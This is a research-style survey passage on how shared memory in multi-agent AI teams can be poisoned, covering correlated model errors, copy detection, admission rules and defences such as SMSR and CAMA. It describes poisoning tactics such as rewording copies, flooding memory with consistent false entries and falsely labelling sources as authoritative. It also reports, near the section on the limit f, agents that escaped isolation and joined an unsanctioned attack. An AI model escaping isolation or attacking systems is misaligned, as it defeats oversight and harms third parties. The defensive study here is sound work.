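
The researchers compared this with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore stated confidence. Each agent scores the other answers itself and discards those it rates below its own, starting with the lowest, up to a limit of F, the assumed number of unreliable neighbours. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds, which takes 91 model calls for a group of seven.

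The table shows how often the stronger honest agents were right before and after the discussion, in groups of seven agents that could all communicate. The first three tests had one lying agent, and the last test had three.

| Test | Model of the stronger honest agents | With stated confidence | With Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
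| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single liar among seven agents was thus enough to ruin the method that had seemed to withstand six malicious agents.

Self-Anchored Consensus did far better, but in all four tests the stronger agents were slightly less accurate after the discussion than before. The gains went to the weaker honest agents, whose accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 26% to 34%. In the HMMT-25 test, all four honest agents solved every problem at the start. The 2f + 1 rule requires four confirmations out of seven for f = 3, so counting the initial answers would have given the right result every time.

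Lee and colleagues also prove that, in networks with enough connections, every answer a reliable agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave to any reliable agent's answer. But the agent assigns these scores itself, so the guarantee is only as good as its judgement. The researchers note that an overconfident agent could discard correct answers and continue to make the same error. They tested only one kind of attack, which relies mainly on false confidence, and false confidence has no effect on a method that ignores stated confidence.

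#### Why a sum is different from an audit

The results of Zheng and colleagues do not contradict the Byzantine generals theorem, which covers agents that may do anything, including lying about their confidence. The theorem also concerns information that an honest agent can get only from others. For example, a lieutenant cannot work out by reasoning alone which order the commander gave.

A mathematics problem is different because its text contains everything needed to solve it. A capable agent can work out the answer without help and reject wrong answers from corrupted agents, however many there are, unless they persuade it to change its own.

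Theoretical work confirms that direct access to the evidence changes what is possible. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings* (2024) considers a group of computers that all need to learn the contents of a file. Each can query the source of the file, but queries are expensive, so they share the work. Suppose that the file has L bits and that a fraction γ of the P computers is honest. If nobody lied, each computer would need about L/(γP) queries on average. With liars, the paper's randomised method needs on the order of

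(L × log L) / (γP)

queries per computer, and it succeeds with high probability even if most of the computers are faulty. The honest ones use the extra queries to settle contradictory reports at the source and to blacklist the computers that lied.

Agents that can open the audit report could also check the claim themselves. If agent 6 reads the relevant page before making its recommendation, it does not need confirmations, and a corrupted majority cannot override what agent 6 has read. Confirmations are for readers that cannot check entries or would take too long to check every one.

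In the original supplier team, only agent 1 had read the report, so m was 1 and the team could not tolerate a corrupted checker. If the company gives two more agents access to the report, the team can tolerate one corrupted checker, although a doctored report could still mislead all three.

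## When agreement among agents is not independent evidence

If three agents open the same audit report and confirm what it says, the team still has only one source. If they also run on the same language model, a weakness in that model could make all three misread the same table. The rule that 2f + 1 checkers can tolerate f corrupted ones is based on the number of agents, and it is of little use for estimating the risk when agents tend to be wrong together, as language models do. In several experiments, panels of 9 to 21 AI judges were worth only about two to four independent ones.

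### Agents, reports and evidence roots

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) distinguishes how many agents contributed, how many reports they filed, and how many evidence roots the reports rest on. An evidence root is the original observation or document from which reports derive. The supplier team could combine these numbers in several ways.

| What happens | Agents | Reports | Evidence roots |
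|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 reads the audit report and files three notes about it | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 1 reads the audit report, and agents 5 and 6 repeat its finding | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three agents each read the audit report | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 1 reads the audit report, an accident register and a former inspector's statement | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A program that counts reports would treat all four cases alike. One that counts agents would rank the last case below the two before it, even though the last case has the most evidence.

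Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already admitted. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. Formally, a report Z is an epistemic Sybil if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where Θ is the unknown fact, such as the audit result, and R stands for the reports already admitted. The expression on the left, called conditional mutual information, measures how much Z would reduce the uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R.

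By this definition, whether a report is an epistemic Sybil does not depend on who wrote it, how original its wording is or whether its author meant to deceive. If agents 5 and 6 repeat agent 1's finding, their reports are epistemic Sybils even though both agents are honest. But when three agents each read the audit report, the later reports can still be useful, because agent 1 may have misread a line that another agent reads correctly.

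Rereading has a limit. If Y is any collection of reports derived only from the evidence E, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

When agents rely only on the same evidence, their reports together cannot contain more information about the fact than that evidence did. If somebody has replaced "failed" with "passed" in the only copy of an audit report, no number of careful readers can recover the true result from that copy.

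The inequality assumes that the reports draw on nothing else, which is not always true of language models. An agent asked only to reword a note might correct it using something it learned in training, and its version would then contain new information.

### Why identical reports can deserve different confidence

Bara proves that no rule can reliably identify and ignore copied reports from the reports alone. Suppose a supplier is equally likely to have passed or failed its audit, any single report is right 70% of the time, and the memory contains two reports that both read "failed".

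1. If one report is a copy of the other, it adds nothing. The probability that the supplier failed is 70%, the same as with one report.
2. If the two reports are independent, both say "failed" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when the supplier did fail, and with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it passed. The probability that it failed is therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%.
3. The two reports look the same in both cases. A rule that sees only the reports has to give the same answer both times, so it must be wrong in at least one case.

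The best compromise between treating the second report as a copy and treating it as independent is to answer about 77%, which is off by 7.2 percentage points in either case. For reports with reliability p, the correct answer is p if one is a copy and p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) if they are independent. These answers differ whenever p is strictly between one half and 1.

The rule in this proof is given each report's reliability but not its lineage, the record of which sources and earlier entries the report came from. Similar wording may be a sign of copying, but two agents that read different documents can also write the same sentence.

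### How many independent reports a group is worth

Most groups of reports fall somewhere between exact copies and full independence. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent reports that such a group is equivalent to. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the formula for votes by comparing variances, and the same steps work for numerical estimates.

Suppose m agents each estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance v, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 when one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the errors are the same.

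1. The variance of the sum of the errors has m terms of size v, one for each agent, and m(m − 1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair of agents.
2. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average error, v × (1 + ρ(m − 1)) / m.
3. The average of k independent estimates would have variance v / k.
4. The two variances are equal when k is

m_eff = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

As m grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

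| Correlation ρ | 3 reports | 10 reports | 30 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.81 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formula treats all pairs of agents as equally correlated. Bara shows that if they are, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the formula measures the information in the reports exactly. For other kinds of evidence it is an approximation.

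#### One model reading one document

Two kinds of error can be common to all the reports on a document. The document itself may be wrong, and agents that run on the same model may misread it in the same way. Bara describes the first by a variance σ² and the reading errors by a variance ν², and writes γ for the correlation between the reading errors of two agents. The correlation between two reports is then

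ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

Bara estimated these quantities for a small language model that read short business memos. The source variance σ² was 2518.7, the reading variance ν² was 5107.8 and the correlation γ was 0.719. Bara does not report ρ, but the formula gives about 0.81 for these figures. However many reports this model makes on one memo, together they are therefore worth at most about 1.2 independent reports. If the reading errors had been independent, ρ would have been 0.33 and the limit about 3.

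More accurate readers would not raise the limit. As ν² approaches zero, each agent's report gets closer to what the document says, so ρ approaches 1 and a second report adds less and less to the first, even though each report is more accurate.

### What happens when a program ignores common sources

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to the same small model. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of a fictional company, a second part's revenue as a percentage of the first, and a third part's as growth over the previous quarter. The agent had to work out the total. The total implied by these figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, which served as the document's own error. Because the companies were fictional, the model could not know their revenue from its training.

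A program then combined the agents' estimates and calculated a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the program treated all reports as independent, its intervals contained the true revenue for 94.0% of companies with one report per company, but for only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. The extra reports made the intervals much narrower without making the estimates much more accurate. With 32 reports, the typical error was more than five times what the stated uncertainty implied.

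With 16 reports, the intervals contained the true value 40.0% of the time when all the reports were on one memo, and 92.7% of the time when each was on a different memo about the same company. The low coverage in the first case was therefore not caused by the number of reports. In the second case, the reports were independent, as assumed, so a program that knew which memo each came from did no better.

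When all 16 reports came from one memo, accounting for their lineage raised the figure from 40.0% to 86.0%. It was still too low because the program treated agents' misreadings of a memo as independent. Once Bara adjusted for the correlation of 0.719, the figure stayed between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. Bara decided to test this correction only after seeing the simpler method fail, but estimated the correlation on a separate set of companies.

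The exact figures apply to one small model and one type of invented document. The experiment also concerned numerical estimates, whereas an entry such as "passed" is either right or wrong. But a team that counts repeated readings of one audit report as separate evidence makes the same mistake as the program.

#### Detecting common sources by their wording

Bara also tested a program that groups reports with similar explanations and counts each group once. For each company, the program received four reports, either all based on one memo or each based on a different memo. Bara replaced the agents' explanations with text from templates to make the wording similar or different without changing the estimates.

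Changing the wording altered the number of groups the program formed by 1.43 on average. Using four memos instead of one altered it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The program grouped together 62% of similarly worded pairs from different memos and separated 85% of differently worded pairs from the same memo. Whatever level of similarity it required to group two texts, at least one of these error rates was about 85% or higher.

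The templates were deliberately artificial, so the test does not show how often such a program would be wrong about ordinary reports. But a corrupted agent can choose its own wording, which is a problem for any admission rule that looks for copies by comparing texts.

### Errors that different models share

Giving each agent its own document removes one shared cause of error. Running the agents on different models may only partly remove another, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

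In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A checker that compares a memory entry with an audit report has a similar task. The models came from seven families of related models and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had been labeled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

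The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli calculated that, allowing for differences in item difficulty, nine equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 94%.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of correctness than it appeared. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

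Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about the labels too. But ambiguity does not explain most of the result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On another test with fixed answers, where judges chose the better of two responses, it was equivalent to 2.0. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

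Changing the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

#### Numerical estimates and debate

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million rough estimates of quantities from 15 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 agents running the same model provide only as much evidence as 1.1 independent agents. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and 30 agents would provide as much evidence as 1.65 independent agents.

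Averaging the answers of 30 agents running on the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if each model's answers had been scattered around the true value, but they were scattered around a wrong value, and averaging does not remove the error they share. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which accounted for less than a fifth of this shared error.

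After three rounds of debate, in which the agents read and revised each other's answers, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the common error had hardly changed. A team that measures its confidence by how closely its agents agree would therefore become much more confident with almost no gain in accuracy.

#### When more voters cannot help

Voting can still work when agents' errors are correlated. Aksu shows that this depends on whether agents are more likely to be wrong than right on some claims. If agents are right more than half the time on every claim, a large enough majority will still almost always be right. But if agents are usually wrong on some claims, adding agents makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them. Kohli's panel faced such claims, since all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

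Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the remaining error under a particular model of how mistakes coincide. Each agent has a hidden score that combines a common component with a component of its own, and the agent errs when the score crosses a threshold. If single agents are right with probability p and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of an infinitely large majority is

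Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Li and Hai estimated the correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation of the hidden scores was about 0.6. At that correlation, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote would still be wrong about 14% of the time even with infinitely many agents. The correlation varied widely between pairs of models, and over most of that range, such a vote would still have between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate.

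Asking one model several times helped even less. The median correlation between its answers was 1.00, so the agents were nearly identical. These correlations are between hidden scores, so they are not directly comparable with Kohli's, which are between the errors themselves.

### How far mixing model families helps

Four studies, including Kohli's, compared models from the same family with models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about images. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. The studies measured error in different ways, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

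| Study | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families | What the whole panel was worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Bugaud | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.5–3.6 of 17 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.6 of 21 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | not measured |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation in every study, but never to near zero. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined two different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After adjusting for the task and the models' ability, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on how often models wrongly approved the same false or faulty items.

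A lower correlation also does less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues call it a false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both checkers would accept a false claim if their errors were independent, and the second is the effect of correlated errors. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. Both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a checker from another family, so that ρ is 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Using two checkers that each accept 15% of false claims, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

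The measured benefit of mixing model families was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Mixing families reduced false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one classifier, but increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. A team should therefore consider a checker's accuracy before considering who developed it.

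Fortuna and Bertalanič reached a similar conclusion about estimates. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each ran on one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model alone. The most accurate model is easy to identify on a benchmark with known answers, but much harder when agents are researching an open question.

#### Giving each family one vote

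If one model family supplies many of the agents, a team can at least prevent it from outvoting the rest. Five of the 17 models in Bugaud's panel belonged to one family. On 1.5–6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark, the most accurate model was right but the ordinary vote was wrong. Bugaud had each family settle on one answer before the families voted, which raised accuracy on these questions from zero to 18–26%.

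But this method also gives weak families more influence. A refined version that weighted stronger families more heavily gained half a percentage point overall on one benchmark but lost slightly more than that on another, which required models to read text in images.

#### Measuring and exposing common errors

A team that has a set of claims with known answers can measure how its own agents err and use the results to choose how many confirmations to require. Li and Hai did this with half of their test items and checked the result on the other half. Majority voting had a loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing a threshold based on how much damage a false entry or a missing one would do reduced the loss to 52.5, which was most of the gain, and accounting for correlated errors reduced it further to 50.8.

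A team without known answers can expose some errors that checkers share by asking each one about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept "the supplier passed" and "the supplier failed", they must both have accepted a false claim. In three of the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could prove an error in only 2–11% of these jointly accepted claims. The check misses the error when the supplier failed but both models accept "passed" and reject "failed", because their answers are consistent.

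Most of these studies used small or older models. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors would not necessarily be more independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

### What happens to the limit f

Correlated errors can weaken the confirmation rule because honest agents may endorse the same false claim, and far more agents may be corrupted than the designer assumed.

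The table illustrates the first problem by extending the earlier calculation to correlated errors. It again assumes one corrupted agent and a 5% error rate for honest agents. The fourth column uses the correlation from Kohli's panel and assumes that the chance of fooling an honest agent varies between claims according to a beta distribution, a standard way to model such variation.

| Agents that check | Confirmations needed | False claims that pass: independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
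|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9.75% | 7.9% | 5% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 5% |

Going from three checkers to seven makes a false entry about 45 times less likely if errors are independent, but cuts the risk by less than half with the correlation that Kohli measured. With only three checkers, correlation slightly lowers the risk, because one mistake by an honest checker is enough to pass a false claim and correlated mistakes affect fewer claims.

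The second problem is more serious because the rule offers no protection once more than f checkers are corrupted. Agents built on the same model may share hidden aims or a weakness to the same planted instruction, so whatever corrupts one can corrupt many. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

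A designer can count groups of agents that might fail together, rather than individual agents, as Malkhi and Reiter do for storage servers in one data centre. All agents on the same model would then count as one checker, and tolerating one corrupted model would require three models, two of which must confirm. Mixing model families may help more against attacks than the error correlations suggest, since an attacker might tailor a planted instruction to one model. But the studies of model families measured ordinary mistakes, not attacks, so they do not show how often a text that fools one model also fools another.

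The team also needs to group agents by what they read. Three agents running different models still depend on one document if they all read the same audit report. To tolerate one doctored document, the team would need three separate sources for the result, such as the report, the auditor's own register and a regulator's file, and two of them would have to agree. Many claims do not have three such sources. The memory can then only record that several agents confirmed the entry from a single document, so that agent 6 does not mistake the number of confirmations for the strength of the evidence.

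Even a complete record of sources can overstate how much evidence there is. Bara points out that two documents with no recorded connection may both depend on an unrecorded third, and that agents may conceal where their reports came from. An attacker can also manufacture sources. If a supplier publishes its false audit result on three websites under different names, three honest agents could each cite a different page, and the entry would appear to have three evidence roots.

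## Deciding which claims enter the shared memory, and removing them later

A list of a claim's sources and confirmations protects the shared memory only if something acts on it, such as an admission rule that decides whether the claim enters. In a benchmark published in September 2026, no rule that a real team could use kept out most false claims while letting in most true ones. Some false claims will therefore get through, and the team will have to remove them later, along with anything other agents built on them. The team can remove more of this material if the memory has a good record of which entries came from which.

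### How the rules decide

The table describes six kinds of rule as the benchmark applied them.

| Admission rule | When it admits a claim |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A cited source supports the claim, and nothing visible contradicts it |
| Independent-source vote | At least two sources support it, counting near-identical sources as one |
| Statistical copy detection (DEPEN) | Enough support remains after the rule discounts sources that probably copied |
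| Consistency check (A-MemGuard) | A language model finds the claim consistent with its cited sources and the five most similar entries |
| Model as judge | A language model reads the claim, its sources and the existing entries, and chooses to admit it |
| Source-type gate | A recent source of an authoritative type, such as an official register, supports it, and nothing contradicts it |

The majority vote here counts the sources a claim cites, not the agents that have checked it, so it is much weaker than a rule that requires f + 1 confirmations.

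Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava developed DEPEN in 2009 to combine conflicting data. A fact usually has one correct value and many possible wrong ones, so two sources that repeatedly make the same mistakes are probably not independent. DEPEN estimates each source's accuracy and gives less weight to suspected copiers. It needs many sources to do this well, and it can wrongly flag sources as copiers when they agree on the truth.

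*A-MemGuard* (2025) describes a defence for an agent's own memory that derives a line of reasoning from each of several related memories, flags any that departs from the consensus, and stores the failures it detects as separate "lessons". The method depends on having enough honest memories to compare. *MemForm* (2026) had to skip the check whenever there was only one record, because there was no consensus to compare it with. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that an attacker can also flood the memory with consistent false entries until they become the consensus. In the supplier team, agent 1's false "passed" may be the only entry about the audit, which would leave nothing to compare it with.

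### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li and colleagues evaluated these rules in their test bed, which has six agents and a separate reader that sees only the shared memory. In each of six rounds, the agents receive scripted sources and propose claims. Each rule can admit a claim, request more evidence, leave the claim with the agent that proposed it, or abstain. The shared memory changes only when a claim is admitted.

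The researchers ran 100 configurations on each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In one scenario, two web pages name different people as the new head of a county board, and an official register confirms one of the names two rounds later. In 40 configurations, one agent receives two sources in the same round, and the second source either copies the first or restates it independently.

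When the memory contained one false entry and no true one, the reader repeated the false answer in 97–99% of probes, depending on the model family. When a true entry stood beside the false one, the reader gave only the false answer in 24 of 160 probes (15%) and both answers in another 46 (29%). A true entry seemed to help less as false entries accumulated. With one true entry against three or more false ones, the reader gave only the false answer in 10 cases (42%), though there were only 24 such cases. A rule that rejects true claims can therefore do harm, because those claims might have kept the reader from repeating a false one.

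#### What each rule let through

The table gives the range across the four model families. The last column covers only scenarios that had a true answer.

| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gives the false answer | Reader gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
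| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independent-source vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The independent-source vote rejected true claims more often than false ones. In the 60 configurations without paired sources, it admitted nothing. The rule cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when each has a single source. It also counted only the sources each claim cited, so it could miss support that a second agent had found. A version that combined evidence from several claims might do better. DEPEN made the same decisions as this rule on three model families and similar ones on Claude.

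The share of false claims rejected can be misleading. With Llama agents, the majority vote rejected 89% of false claims, but the reader still gave the false answer 45% of the time, compared with 47% when the memory admitted everything. The agents kept restating the same falsehood, and one admitted version was enough to mislead the reader.

When models judged which claims to admit, Qwen admitted every claim, while Claude rejected about half of its agents' false claims but also more than half of the true ones. A-MemGuard's consistency check stopped none of the false claims from Qwen and Claude agents, 1% of those from Gemma agents and 18% of those from Llama agents. With Claude, it held back about half of all claims but none of the false ones, because every false claim came with a source that supported it.

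The source-type gate did best, but the scenarios suited it. With it, the reader was right 90% of the time in scenarios where an authoritative source confirmed the truth, but never in the mixed scenarios, where the gate admitted no claims.

#### Copies, rewording and false labels

The test with paired sources checked whether a rule could count a false claim and its copy as one piece of evidence. The table shows how often the reader then gave the false answer.

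| Admission rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independent-source vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| DEPEN | 0% | 65% | 72% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewording defeated the rules that look for copies, as one would expect from Bara's proof about copied reports. The source-type gate still rejected the reworded copies, but because they were web text, not because it detected copying. It admitted the same text once that text was falsely labeled as a register document.

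For the last row, the researchers gave the independent-source vote the true record of which source had copied which. No real rule has this information, so the test shows the best that copy detection could achieve. The rule rejected every claim supported only by copies, whether true or false. But when two independent sources supported a claim, the rule admitted false claims in 95% of configurations and true claims in 90%. Knowing every copy relation prevents a team from counting one source twice, but it doesn't help when two separate sources are both wrong.

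#### How far the results apply

All the scenarios are invented, so the benchmark cannot measure how often these failures happen in practice. Several comparisons use only 10 configurations per model family, and the protective effect of a true entry appeared in only one type of scenario. A language model classified claims as false or not, and its labels matched a human annotator's first judgement on 87% of 120 examples.

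The researchers also wrote the false sources in advance. An attacker who knew the admission rule could adapt to it, and would get around the source-type gate by labeling every false document as authoritative. The 70% in the table is therefore a better guide to an attack than the gate's overall rate of 6–9%.

Better rules may be possible. In a separate test on 400 fixed cases, two simple trained classifiers chose the correct action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. The classifiers needed all the evidence in a case at once, so the researchers could not run them in the live team.

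### Sending doubtful claims to a person

When a claim's sources may depend on each other, neither admitting nor rejecting it is a good option. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) adds a third, human review. Its system, GovMem, groups similar observations into one proposed entry and counts support only after merging observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event. It then searches for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies (for example, whether "passed" refers to this year's audit) before choosing an outcome.

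The researchers tested GovMem on 120 proposed entries from their own project's records. Human annotators had judged 67 of them safe to store.

| Rule | Entries admitted | Unsafe entries among them | Entries sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit every repeated claim | 120 | 53 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 |
| Review everything without independent support | 61 | 2 | 59 |

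GovMem admitted only one unsafe entry, but it sent 69% of entries to a person for review. The simple rule in the last row was almost as safe, needed fewer reviews and admitted nearly twice as many good entries. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and present GovMem as one possible design, not the best one.

The simple rule performed far worse in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, where it admitted at most 13% of true claims and up to a third of false ones. In that test, the rule had to recognise copies by their wording, and claims sent for review stayed out of the shared memory because there was no reviewer to decide on them.

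GovMem also failed a harder test. The researchers selected 133 proposed entries from public records of coding agents, including 72 that GovMem's method would have admitted and 11 that had passed a stricter verification step. Human reviewers found none of them safe to admit automatically. For the 11, the verification was typically standard output from a testing tool, which did not support the claim itself. The researchers deliberately chose difficult entries, so the result doesn't give a general error rate. Human review is imperfect too, as the two reviewers initially agreed on the decision for only 59% of the entries.

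### What a certified defence guarantees

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, offers something that the other methods lack, a mathematical upper limit on how often an attack can succeed. SMSR stands for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval. It accepts that some false entries will get in and tries to prevent any one of them from deciding an answer:

1. When an agent writes an entry, a server adds a code computed from the entry and a secret key.
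2. When a question comes up, the software retrieves the 20 most relevant entries with valid codes.
3. It picks five of these at random and has a model answer from them alone. It does this five times, with a new random selection each time.
4. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software returns an answer with the most common label.

The first step stops an outsider who writes directly to the database. In Sharma's tests, it reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. It doesn't stop a corrupted contributor, whose entries also get valid codes.

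The guarantee against corrupted contributors comes from the random selection. If t of the m retrieved entries are false and each selection contains k entries, the probability that a selection contains no false entry is

C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one false entry among 20 and selections of five, this is 75%, so each selection has a 25% chance of containing the false entry. To obtain a majority, the attacker needs it in at least three of the five selections. The probability of that is

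10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This is an upper limit because the model might not act on the false entry every time it reads it. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. In another test, where the attacker could only ask questions and had to get the agent to write the false entry, SMSR reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 5%.

#### The assumptions behind the limit

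The limit rises quickly with the number of false entries. With 20 retrieved entries, it is 40.2% for two false entries and 68.4% for three. Keeping it below 10% requires retrieving 21 entries for one false entry, 39 for two and 57 for three.

t counts entries, not corrupted contributors, and one contributor can write many. Honest agents can also increase t. If agent 5 repeats "passed" in its risk summary, two of the retrieved entries are false although only one agent is corrupted, and the limit rises from about 10% to 40%. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, but an honest agent's reworded summary might pass both checks.

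The judge must also recognise a malicious answer. Sharma specified the correct and malicious answers for every test scenario. In the supplier team, a judge could identify "passed" as the malicious answer only if it already had the audit result, in which case the team could get the result directly from the judge.

The certificate does not guarantee a correct answer, because "neither" can win. If the true result of the audit appears in only one of the 20 retrieved entries, most selections will leave it out too. In Sharma's tests, however, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell only from 90% to 85%. The proof limits the chance of a malicious majority, but the software returns the most common of three labels, so if the labels split two, two and one, it could return a malicious answer without a majority, depending on how it breaks ties.

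SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one. Sharma leaves for future work the extension of SMSR to teams, where one agent's output becomes another's memory.

Sharma also tested a check modelled on A-MemGuard, which reduced the attack's success rate to 3.8%. This version compared the model's answers with and without memory, and used the answer without memory if they differed. The questions were about an invented company's policies, so the model had no knowledge that could match the false entry. For the same reason, the check would probably discard many true entries.

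### Weighing entries when a question comes up

A team can also keep conflicting entries and decide between them at the time of reading. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, do this with a system called CAMA, which tries to count separate pieces of evidence instead of entries. A trained model assigns the retrieved entries to groups that seem to rest on the same evidence. The presence of a group is the strongest assignment of any single entry to it, so ten copies add no more than one. If pⱼ is group j's share of the total presence, the effective number of independent sources is

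N_eff = 1 / (sum of pⱼ² over all groups)

For example, three notes based on one audit report and a fourth based on a regulator's register form two groups. If both are fully present, each has a share of one half, so N_eff is 1 / (¼ + ¼) = 2.

If this number is too low or the competing answers are too close, CAMA searches the memory again with a different query or follows a recorded link from an entry to the one it came from. It can take up to three such steps. Tracing agent 5's risk summary back to agent 1's note would show that the two have a single source.

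In one set of tests, copies of a wrong claim outnumbered the evidence for the right answer. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CAMA answered correctly in 71% of these cases, compared with 34% for majority voting and 61% for the best existing method. Its success rate fell to 65% when it could not trace links. CAMA used about 4.6 times as many tokens as ordinary retrieval.

The researchers had created the copies and recorded their origins, but an attacker would not leave such a record. CAMA also needs the right answer to be somewhere in the memory. If only agent 1 has written about the audit, CAMA can find only the false source.

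### Removing an entry and what agents built on it

None of the rules in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark removed entries, so all 1,695 false entries they admitted stayed in memory. The test bed supported contesting, demoting or replacing agents' entries, but no rule used these options.

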